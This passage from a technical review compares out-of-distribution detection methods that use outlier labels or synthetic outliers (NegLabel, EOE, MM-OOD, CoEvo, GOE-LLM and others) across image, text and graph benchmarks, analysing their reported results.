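NegLabel's score is the share of the softmax total that goes to the ID names. It adds up the shares of all the ID names, while EOE takes only the largest. Adding them helps because CLIP often confuses similar classes, such as a husky and an Alaskan malamute, and an image that fits both names moderately well should still count as ID if both are on the list.

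The temperature τ is 0.01, so a name whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose similarity is 0.05 higher gets about 148 times the weight. Close matches therefore have the influence that EOE gives them by subtracting the best outlier match.

The zebra example from EOE shows how such a detector can work without a label for the zebra. Suppose the ID names are again horse and truck, but none of the 500 outlier labels names anything like a zebra. The numbers are invented:

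| Photograph | Cosine with "horse" | Cosines with the 500 labels | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor horse photo | 0.26 | All 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Zebra photo | 0.27 | All 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Zebra photo | 0.27 | 100 at 0.22, the rest 0.18 | 0.58 |

If the labels fit both photographs equally badly, the zebra scores higher than the horse. If a hundred labels, perhaps words such as "striped" or names of African plants, fit the zebra slightly better, its score falls well below the horse's. None of those labels fits the zebra photograph as well as "horse" does, but together they account for about 39% of the softmax total.

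The same addition can also lower the scores of ID images, because 10,000 poor matches may add up. To limit this, NegLabel divides the labels into 100 groups of 100, calculates a score for each group and averages the results. A single label can then lower the final score by at most 0.01. This protects an ID image that happens to match one label, but it also means that an outlier must match many labels to be rejected, whereas EOE relies on the single best match.

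### The argument for many labels

Jiang and colleagues support the long list with a simplified model. Suppose each label "matches" an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an outlier with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other labels. The detector counts the matches and rejects images with too many. Among M labels, an outlier has on average $M(p_2-p_1)$ more matches than an ID image, while the random variation in the counts grows only with $\sqrt{M}$. With a normal approximation, this gives

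$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p_1$ is 2% and $p_2$ is 3%, FPR95 is about 52% with 500 labels, 31% with 1,000 and 10% with 2,000. With 10,000 it is practically zero. Labels that are individually almost useless would make an excellent detector together.

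The measured results on ImageNet-1K improve more slowly and then get worse:

| Labels | How chosen | Average far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Furthest from the ID names | 36.14% |
| 10,000 | Furthest from the ID names | 25.40% |
| 20,000 | Furthest from the ID names | 26.56% |
| 50,000 | Furthest from the ID names | 31.67% |
| 10,000 | At random | 34.69% |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model overstates the benefit of adding labels. Real labels overlap in meaning, so a hundredth word for furniture adds little. A longer list also has to include words closer to the ID classes, which raises $p_1$. If $p_1$ exceeds $p_2$, more labels make detection worse.

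Using random words as outlier labels gives half of NegLabel's improvement over MCM. Some of that half may come from NegLabel's different score, since MCM doesn't sum over the ID names and used a different temperature in most of its original tests. The rule for selecting words accounts for the remaining nine points. Grouping lowers FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40% when the words are selected by this rule, but changes it by only 0.13 points when they are random.

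With its shortest list, of 1,000 selected words, NegLabel has an FPR95 of 36.14%, whereas EOE reached 30.09% with 500 labels from GPT-3.5. The two methods use different scoring functions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a label from a language model is more useful than one from the dictionary. NegLabel compensates with a much longer list.

### Distant names or look-alikes?

An outlier label helps if it fits outliers better than ID images. EOE is designed to improve the fit to outliers, and NegLabel to reduce the fit to ID images. The two methods can be compared on the datasets where both were tested, although the results come from different papers.

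The NegLabel results for SSB-hard and NINCO come from *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used NegLabel as a baseline for a newer method. All figures below are FPR95 with CLIP's ViT-B/16, and each method's result appears next to the MCM result from the same paper.

| ID classes and outliers | MCM | NegLabel | MCM | EOE |
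|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, iNaturalist | 32.20% | 1.91% | 30.92% | 12.29% |
| ImageNet-1K, SUN | 38.80% | 20.53% | 37.59% | 20.40% |
| ImageNet-1K, Places | 46.20% | 35.59% | 44.71% | 30.16% |
| ImageNet-1K, Textures | 58.50% | 43.56% | 57.85% | 57.53% |
| ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 | 6.00% | 5.10% | 5.00% | 4.20% |
| ImageNet-20, ImageNet-10 | 13.04% | 4.60% | 17.40% | 13.93% |
| ImageNet-1K, SSB-hard and NINCO (average) | 79.02% | 69.45% | 84.06% | 79.81% |

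On the far sets, the two MCM columns differ by no more than 1.5 points, so the comparison is reasonably fair. NegLabel is clearly better on iNaturalist and textures, EOE is better on Places, and they tie on SUN. NegLabel averages 25.40% and EOE averages 30.09%.

These results are consistent with what each set of labels covers. WordNet lists many plants and animals, which probably explains the near-perfect result on iNaturalist. It also includes adjectives, which suit textures better than EOE's landscapes do. EOE's many descriptions of scenery give it an advantage only on Places, one of the sets of scene photographs.

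EOE does not outperform NegLabel on near outliers, where its principle should work best because a look-alike of an ID class is more likely to resemble the outliers. With ImageNet-10 as ID, both methods remove about 15% of MCM's errors. With ImageNet-20, NegLabel removes 65% and EOE 20%. Labels such as "salamander", which resemble ID classes in ImageNet-20, may limit EOE's performance.

Jiang and colleagues also paired ImageNet-10 with ImageNet-100, a list of 100 ImageNet classes. NegLabel lowered FPR95 from 60.00% to 40.20% with ImageNet-100 as ID, and from 2.50% to 1.68% with ImageNet-10 as ID. The length of the ID list again matters more than the choice of labels.

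On SSB-hard and NINCO, NegLabel's FPR95 is ten points lower than EOE's, and its average AUROC is higher (75.18% against 71.65%). NegLabel's gain over MCM in that row is less reliable. Tang and colleagues also report an average FPR95 of 68.54% for MCM on three far sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). Given the iNaturalist and Textures figures above, the average would be lower than that even if MCM's FPR95 on OpenImage-O were 100%, so their two MCM results must come from different set-ups.

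These results favour NegLabel in both the far and the near regime, but they don't prove that distant names are better. The two methods also use different scoring functions and put each name in a different sentence, "The nice …" for NegLabel and "a photo of a …" for EOE. Changing the sentence alone moved EOE's result on textures by more than three points. Running EOE's labels through NegLabel's scoring function would show how much the names contribute.

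With fine-grained outliers, however, NegLabel's rule excludes the names that would help. If every ID class is a bird, the rule leaves out all other bird names because they are close to the whole ID list. The remaining words should fit images of listed and unlisted birds about equally badly. If their total contribution is a constant C, the score becomes A/(A + C), where A is the sum over the ID names. This score ranks images by A alone, as the Energy score does at a temperature of 0.01.

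By this argument, NegLabel should perform about as well as the plain baselines on fine-grained outliers, where MaxLogit and Energy averaged 64% and 66% and EOE reached 60.52%. This prediction is based on the formula rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a language model is most useful when the detector needs other members of the same category. Outlier Label Exposure, a 2024 method, instead addresses this gap by adding artificial vectors between the ID names and the outlier labels.

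The two principles can also be combined. *NegAS* (2026), an object detection method, has a language model propose names and keeps those furthest from the ID list. Its stated rule ranks each candidate by its *lowest* similarity to any ID name. Taken literally, this would favour "zebra" when the ID list contains "horse" and "truck", because a zebra is very unlike a truck, even though it closely resembles a horse. NegLabel's percentile avoids this problem by focusing on the closest ID names.

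### Showing pictures to the model that writes the labels

EOE's language model has to work out what the ID classes look like from their names alone. MM-OOD, the method of Xu and colleagues, gives a multimodal model, usually LLaVA, pictures as well as names, and keeps EOE's score.

For near outliers, MM-OOD first picks a representative photograph for each ID class, the one whose CLIP vector is closest to the class average. It then gives LLaVA this photograph, the class name and a slightly modified version of EOE's near prompt. One worked example lists gray wolf, black stone and red panda as look-alikes of a husky.

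Because of this step, the near version of MM-OOD needs photographs sorted by class, whereas EOE needs only the names of the ID classes. The detector needs no training, but a user who has such photographs could also train a classifier.

The near results are better than EOE's with the same model:

| ID classes and outliers | MCM | MaxLogit | EOE | MM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 | 5.72% | 12.80% | 7.01% | 3.84% |
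| ImageNet-20, ImageNet-10 | 9.05% | 6.72% | 6.37% | 5.18% |
| Average | 7.39% | 9.76% | 6.69% | 4.51% |

If the test sets are the same size as Cao and colleagues', MM-OOD improves on EOE by about 32 images in 1,000 with ImageNet-10 as ID and six in 500 with ImageNet-20. In its own paper, NegLabel averages 4.85% on the same pairs, almost as good as MM-OOD, without using photographs or a multimodal model. Compared with the MCM result in each method's own paper, NegLabel removes 49% of the errors and MM-OOD removes 39%.

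For far outliers, ID photographs made detection worse because they kept LLaVA's suggestions close to the ID classes. The far version therefore uses none, and works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 sorts the ID names into a set number of broad categories.
2. In the "sketch" step, LLaVA suggests outlier labels from text alone, and the procedure keeps the one least like the category.
3. In the "generate" step, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws a picture of that label.
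4. In the "elaborate" step, LLaVA receives the picture together with the text and writes the final labels.

LLaVA's suggestions tend to stay close to the image it is given, which helps here because a generated picture of something remote should lead to remote suggestions.

The benefit on ImageNet-1K is very small. The table gives the average FPR95 on the four far sets:

| Broad categories | EOE with LLaVA | MM-OOD |
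|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.40% | 59.59% |
| 300 | 58.27% | 57.34% |
| 500 | 58.49% | 57.91% |

MM-OOD improves on EOE by less than one point in each row. Both methods' scores are much worse than MCM's, which were 42.77% and 43.93% in the two papers that tested it on these sets. On iNaturalist, MM-OOD accepts about 70% of the outliers, more than twice MCM's share. The test images may differ between the papers, but these results give no reason to think that LLaVA's labels are better than no labels on ImageNet-1K.

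Xu and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's labels with random WordNet words, using birds as the ID classes. Average FPR95 rose only from 3.90% to 4.30%. They argue that random words are too scattered, with some close to the ID classes and others far away. NegLabel's selection rule addresses that problem, so NegLabel is a more demanding comparison than random words.

For users who do not know which outliers to expect, they suggest mixing labels from the near and far procedures, half from each by default. Users would then not have to choose between near and far, but the near half would still require ID photographs.

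MM-OOD uses the multimodal model only to prepare the labels, not to classify test images. One could instead give the model each test image with the list of ID names and ask whether any name fits. This would avoid guessing outlier names but take much more computation, because a model with seven billion parameters would have to process every image along with up to 1,000 class names, whereas NegLabel's comparison takes about a millisecond. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would also require a graded score, such as the probability the model assigns to "yes", rather than a plain yes or no.

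### Better dictionaries and labels that change during testing

Several later methods build on NegLabel. In 2024, Chen, Gao and Xu introduced the conjugated semantic pool (CSP), which combines broad category names with descriptive adjectives. A phrase such as "rough surface" can cover many objects that share an appearance. Tang and colleagues report that CSP reduces FPR95 on textures from NegLabel's 43.56% to 25.52%.

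AdaNeg, also from 2024, keeps NegLabel's words and stores the vectors of test images that it has confidently judged to be ID or OOD. It compares later images with both the words and the stored vectors. This lets it learn from outliers in the test data, which neither EOE nor NegLabel can do.

Tang and colleagues extend this idea with CoEvo, which also changes the list of words. It starts with the outlier labels from NegLabel or CSP and gives each test image a preliminary score, with a weight of 0.8 on the text and 0.2 on the stored images. It then divides recent scores into two groups, using the threshold that minimizes the variance within each group. CoEvo ignores images close to the threshold when it updates its lists.

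If an image looks like an outlier, CoEvo expands the outlier labels with the five unused dictionary words that fit it best. If the image looks ID, it adds the five that fit worst. It stores the image vector with the matching group, then scores the image again with the weights reversed, because the stored images should now be more informative than the words.

The table gives results from Tang and colleagues, with ImageNet-1K as ID:

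| Method | FPR95, four far sets | FPR95, SSB-hard and NINCO | AUROC, SSB-hard and NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 25.40% | 69.45% | 75.18% |
| CSP | 17.51% | 73.14% | 74.88% |
| AdaNeg | 18.92% | 67.51% | 76.70% |
| CoEvo, starting from NegLabel | 10.22% | 64.64% | 75.37% |
| LAPT, which involves training | 23.40% | 58.94% | 82.63% |

The main claim about CoEvo is that it reduces FPR95 by 45.98%. This is a relative reduction, from AdaNeg's 18.92% to 10.22%, or 8.7 percentage points. CSP has a lower far-OOD FPR95 than AdaNeg, and CoEvo's relative reduction compared with CSP is about 42%.

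Most of the improvement comes from the images. The NegLabel baseline has an FPR95 of 24.97%. Updating only the words lowers it to 21.77%, updating only the stored images lowers it to 17.41%, and updating both lowers it to 10.22%. Better words seem to help mainly when the detector can also collect examples of what it rejects.

Almost all the progress is on far outliers. From NegLabel to CoEvo, far FPR95 fell by more than half, but AUROC on the near-outlier sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, rose by only 0.19 points. CSP did slightly worse than NegLabel on these sets. Near-outlier detection probably improved less because an adaptive detector learns from its own predictions. Most of those predictions are right for far outliers, but with near outliers the detector will often store an unlisted animal as an example of a listed one.

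Adaptation also depends on how common outliers are. Tang and colleagues varied the mixture, with ImageNet-1K as ID and SUN as the outliers:

| ID images per outlier | NegLabel | AdaNeg | CoEvo, starting from NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 23.00% | 28.00% | 17.00% |
| 1 to 1 | 21.55% | 8.01% | 5.27% |
| 100 to 1 | 19.69% | 17.40% | 14.77% |

CoEvo makes a quarter as many errors as NegLabel when half the images are outliers, but three-quarters as many when only one in 101 is, because it then has few outliers to learn from. Many deployed systems would be closer to the second case, so the standard benchmark, with its large outlier sets, probably overstates how much adaptation helps. An image's score also depends on which images came before it, so the same photograph could be accepted at one time and rejected at another.

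### When nobody can name the outliers

All the label-based methods assume that words can describe the outliers that might appear. This is doubtful in medical imaging, because an unusual scan may come from a different scanner or show a finding that the image model has no good name for. *CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) avoids outlier labels and instead describes the ID images in more detail.

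CLASP uses versions of CLIP adapted to medicine. It compares each image with the ID descriptions at several layers of the image encoder and keeps every similarity, because two images can have the same highest similarity but very different patterns overall. It combines these similarities with a compressed image vector and fits a single normal distribution to the combined features of unlabelled ID images. It treats an image as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that distribution is large.

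CLASP reached an AUROC of 87.54% on near outliers in a test on microscope images of tissue, using the medical model UniMedCLIP and 1,815 unlabelled ID images for fitting. Those outliers include changes in how laboratories produced the images as well as in what the images show, so the figure isn't comparable with results on NINCO. With another model, BioMedCLIP, a detector that used only the image vectors outperformed CLASP. Islam and colleagues also report that shifts in meaning, such as a chest X-ray with an unlisted finding, remain difficult for CLASP.

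## Does the idea work for text and graphs?

EOE relies on CLIP to compare an image with any name that a language model suggests. An ordinary text classifier learns its classes from labelled texts, so it cannot use a new name such as "maths problem" without examples. The language model therefore has to write whole texts, and the classifier has to train on them, as in the original outlier exposure method.

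### Invented texts

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. One task was to label comments on news sites as toxic or non-toxic. Another was to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, where harm meant non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating.

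They call outliers near if they come from the same domain as the ID texts but from other classes, and far if they come from a different domain. To produce near outliers, the language model receives some real ID texts in a single prompt and writes new texts on another subject. Far outliers take two stages because ID texts would be poor examples of them. For instance, the language model first writes ten maths questions, then receives some of them as examples for writing further questions with worked answers. A filter removes texts that are malformed, repetitive, or unusually long or short.

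The detector is a smaller language model, Llama-2 13B, fine-tuned to sort texts into three classes: positive (harmless), negative (toxic or harmful) and neutral (outlier). Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each outlier dataset, usually on 6,000 texts spread about evenly over the classes. They compared it with a detector trained on real outliers from the same dataset, and with four scores that need no outliers, including the top softmax probability and Energy. The table gives FPR95:

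| ID texts | Outliers | Best score without outliers | Invented outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Maths problems (far) | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| News comments | Python exercises (far) | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| News comments | Film reviews (near) | 61.89% | 10.16% | 0.055% |
| News comments | Statements about minorities (near) | 83.83% | 12.66% | 4.79% |
| Chatbot answers | Maths problems (far) | 24.49% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
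| Chatbot answers | Python exercises (far) | 34.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Chatbot answers | Sexual content, drugs and weapons (near) | 89.71% | 55.78% | 22.00% |
| Chatbot answers | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 91.67% | 66.38% | 50.56% |

Invented texts work as well as real ones for detecting far outliers, but not near ones. The last row is hard even for a detector trained on real outliers. Similarly, CLIP still mixes up sparrow species even when given all their names.

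Scores that don't use outliers do surprisingly badly on maths problems. With news comments as ID, the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 41.11%, so the classifier tended to be more confident about maths problems than about comments. This would make sense if it classifies maths problems as clearly non-toxic.

Abbas and colleagues also applied the method to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. They used Starling-RM-7B-alpha, which had a win rate of 98% on ordinary chat in a standard benchmark but only 58% on reasoning, so its scores for maths and code are unreliable. They left the model unchanged and added a single layer that flags maths and code inputs. The layer was right 94.80% of the time after training on invented outliers and 95.20% after training on real ones.

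### What the prompts reveal

Abbas and colleagues present the method as removing the need for outlier data. Their prompts contain no real outliers, but they describe the test sets closely. For the test set of film reviews, they prompt the language model to write film reviews, and for the set of statements about minorities, they list the groups to cover. For the harm datasets, the prompts name and define the same categories that are used as outliers.

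A user of EOE chooses only between far, near and fine-grained prompts. When Noda and colleagues reran it, they used one far prompt for the standard far sets and one near prompt for all the harder tests. The text results are therefore closer to EOE's oracle runs, in which CLIP was given the true OOD names, than to its ordinary results.

One experiment tests detectors on outliers that the prompts did not describe. A detector trained on invented maths problems and invented statements about minorities had an FPR95 of 0% on Python exercises. This suggests that training on one far topic can help with another. Every detector in the experiment had trained on the near topic, so the results do not show whether the method can handle an unexpected near outlier.

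It is also debatable whether all these texts are outliers. The statements about minorities come from ToxiGen, a dataset with the same two classes as the news comments, toxic and non-toxic. In the terms used for images, this is mostly a covariate shift. The detector failed to label 145 of the statements as neutral, but it correctly classified 111 of those as toxic or non-toxic, which a moderator would probably prefer to a rejection.

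The line between near and far is as unsettled for text as it is for images. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for building text classifiers, uses four levels of distance: held-out classes from the same broad category, held-out classes from other categories, texts from another dataset and domain, and gibberish. Film reviews would probably count as far on that scale if the ID texts were news comments.

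### Side effects on the classifier

Adding a third class can make the classifier worse at its original task. With sexual content, drugs and weapons as outliers, accuracy on the ID texts fell from 83.54% to 68.91%. Training on real outliers also lowered accuracy, to 73.52%, so much of the loss probably comes from the similarity between the ID texts and the outliers.

A separate detector avoids this problem by leaving the original classifier unchanged. When Abbas and colleagues tested this on news comments, accuracy stayed at 92.04%. FPR95 was 8.13% on film reviews and 14.47% on statements about minorities, close to the three-class results. They did not report the same test for harm detection, where accuracy fell most.

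Better outlier detection does not always reduce classification errors. In another experiment, a detector discarded the texts it scored as most likely to be outliers, and a fixed classifier labelled the rest. Discarding 20% of a mixture of news comments and ToxiGen statements removed 60% of the outliers with the detector trained on invented texts, compared with 34% with one baseline score.

On both near sets for harm detection, however, the top softmax probability led to slightly fewer errors overall than the trained detector. With sexual content, drugs and weapons as outliers, it removed only 27% of them, while the trained detector removed 44% at the same discard rate. But it also discarded many ID texts that the classifier was unsure about.

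### Outliers in a graph

A text-attributed graph is a network in which each node has a text. In Cora, a common test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers on seven topics, and the links are citations. A graph neural network classifies each paper from its own text and the papers linked to it. The whole graph is usually available during training, including unlabelled papers on topics outside the ID list.

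Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, introduced GOE-LLM, which obtains outliers for such a graph in either of two ways:

- **Identifier.** The method samples 200 unlabelled nodes and gives their texts to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, with the names of the ID classes. The model picks a class for each node or answers "none". Nodes marked "none" become training outliers.
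- **Generator.** GPT-4o-mini receives the name of each OOD class and writes ten texts for it, such as titles and abstracts of imaginary papers. A text encoder turns them into vectors, which the method adds to the graph's data as new nodes.

Both versions then train a small graph network on 20 labelled nodes per ID class. The training objective adds a penalty to the usual classification loss. Write $E(v)$ for the energy of node v, defined with a minus sign so that it is low for ID nodes. With $V_I$ as the labelled ID nodes and $V_O$ as the training outliers, the penalty is

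$$\frac{1}{|V_I|}\sum_{v\in V_I}\max(0,\,E(v)-m_{\text{in}})^2+\frac{1}{|V_O|}\sum_{v\in V_O}\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(v))^2$$

The penalty applies to an ID node only if its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and to an outlier only if its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The paper omits the minus sign from the score, which contradicts its statement that high scores indicate outliers.

The table gives AUROC on 500 ID nodes and 500 outliers per graph, averaged over five runs:

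| Graph | Best without outliers | Identifier | Generator | Best with real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (computer science papers) | 91.11% | 92.64% | 92.21% | 93.71% |
| Citeseer (computer science papers) | 77.57% | 81.07% | 79.56% | 83.48% |
| Pubmed (diabetes papers) | 66.27% | 89.85% | 79.08% | 88.52% |
| Wiki-CS (Wikipedia articles) | 89.15% | 90.14% | 90.02% | 91.66% |

The identifier comes within about 2.5 points of training on real outliers on three graphs and beats it on Pubmed. The paper's headline gain of 23.5 percentage points, which it writes as 23.5%, is over the best method without outliers on Pubmed.

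The identifier and the generator have a weakness on Wiki-CS that AUROC does not show. With outliers as the positive class, their FPR95 was 77.28% and 72.88% respectively, compared with 42.48% for ordinary outlier exposure with real nodes. GNNSafe++, the other method that used real outliers, had 76.68%.

GOE-LLM relies on some real information about outliers, although Xu, Yao and colleagues describe it as using no real OOD nodes. The identifier trains on real outliers from the graph, which a language model labels instead of a person. The generator invents its texts but needs the true names of the OOD classes. The researchers also chose the penalty's weight using validation nodes that included labelled outliers.

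The identifier has the higher AUROC on all four graphs, even though it isn't given the names of the OOD classes and makes many labelling errors. Real texts with unreliable labels may be more useful than invented texts with correct ones. However, the two versions use different numbers of outliers. Pubmed has only one OOD class, so the generator produced just ten papers. Increasing this to 20 raised the generator's AUROC from 79.08% to 80.43%, still well below the identifier's 89.85%.

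The trained detector also outperforms the language model that labelled its outliers. GPT-4o-mini classified 71.9% of the test nodes correctly as ID or OOD on Cora, 72.6% on Citeseer, 84.1% on Pubmed and 74.7% on Wiki-CS. AUROC equals accuracy for yes-or-no answers on equal numbers of ID nodes and outliers, so these figures can be compared with the detector's AUROC. The detector's AUROC is higher on every graph, by 6 to 21 points. The graph network can average out some labelling errors and uses the links between nodes.

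### A less favourable rerun

A later comparison reverses part of this result. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Both Topology and Text Matter*, tested GOE-LLM against GRASP, which uses no language model. GRASP spreads outlier scores along the graph's links, since a paper linked to many outliers is probably an outlier itself. The table compares AUROC in the two papers, using GOE-LLM's identifier for the original:

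| Graph | GRASP, original | GOE-LLM, original | GRASP, rerun | GOE-LLM, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.11% | 92.64% | 93.96% | 89.44% |
| Citeseer | 73.29% | 81.07% | 83.53% | 79.26% |
| Pubmed | 66.27% | 89.85% | 88.08% | 86.10% |
| Wiki-CS | 86.74% | 90.14% | 93.53% | 78.42% |

GRASP also won on the two other graphs in the rerun. The set-ups differ, with four OOD classes for Cora in the rerun and three in the original. Zhu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, so neither paper is a neutral test. Still, GRASP's 22-point rise on Pubmed suggests GOE-LLM's largest gain depended heavily on the set-up.

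Zhu and colleagues point out that a language model working only from the ID names may invent outliers unlike any in the graph, while one that labels real nodes may mark ID nodes as outliers. Their results don't clearly favour using real nodes, since LLMGuard, which invents outliers from the ID names, had a lower FPR95 than GOE-LLM on all six graphs.

Their method, LG-Plug, tries to reduce labelling errors by grouping similar nodes and asking the language model about a few typical members of each. It uses a group's nodes as outliers only if the most common answers include no ID class. Adding LG-Plug to GRASP lowered average FPR95 over the six graphs from 37.3% to 24.5%, this time with ID as the positive class. GOE-LLM averaged 58.8%. A language model can therefore improve a strong graph detector, but its labels seem to need checking first.

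### Names for graph nodes

A list of names can still work on graphs if a model can compare nodes with text. *GLIP-OOD* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses GraphCLIP, a pre-trained model that places a node's neighbourhood and a class name in the same space. GPT-4o-mini reads 80 or 120 unlabelled nodes and, when a node fits no ID class, generates a category name for it. GraphCLIP then compares every node with the ID names and a selection of the generated ones, without further training.

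This is the closest counterpart to EOE, but its language model reads real data that may include outliers. Average AUROC over four graphs was 77.5% with the invented names and 88.9% with the true OOD names. The best detector trained on labelled ID nodes for each graph averaged 82.4%. As with EOE, much of the possible benefit depends on finding the right names. On Cora, the invented names gave 75.73%, below the 78.68% from a text encoder that used only the ID names.

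The methods ask different things of the language model and the user:

| Method | Information for the language model | What the language model supplies | Is the detector trained for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOE | ID names, plus the shared category for fine-grained outliers | Outlier names | No |
| Invented texts | A description of the outliers, plus ID texts for near outliers | Whole texts | Yes |
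| GOE-LLM identifier | ID names and unlabelled nodes | Labels for real nodes | Yes |
| GOE-LLM generator | True OOD names | Whole texts | Yes |
| GLIP-OOD | ID names and unlabelled nodes | Outlier names | No |

### Does distance still matter?

For text, the gap between near and far outliers remains even when the prompts describe the outliers. The graph results do not measure this gap, because the outliers are held-out classes from the same graph and the researchers did not sort them by distance. Pubmed's classes are three kinds of diabetes research, which is closer to EOE's fine-grained regime than to its far one. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) describes a way to build a test that would measure the gap, using a language model to hold out either the classes most similar to the remaining ones or those least similar.

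The usual order can reverse on medical images. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested versions of CLIP trained on medical images. In their eye test, the ID classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy, and the outliers were two other eye diseases. MCM's AUROC on unlisted diseases was only 53.9% for eyes, 53.7% for chest images and 55.9% for tissue samples.

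They described the ID classes in more detail, including lesion appearance and body part, but did not test invented outlier names. The added detail raised the three figures to 66.7%, 71.1% and 63.0%. On everyday photographs, which should be the easiest outliers, it lowered the chest model's AUROC from 62.9% to 35.1%. Ju and colleagues observe that some medical models assign nearly all such photographs to one class with high confidence.

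A general-purpose CLIP model failed to classify the medical images but separated them from everyday photographs with an AUROC of 99%. A hospital could therefore use a general model to reject unrelated photographs and a medical model to look for unlisted diseases, although Ju and colleagues did not test that combination.
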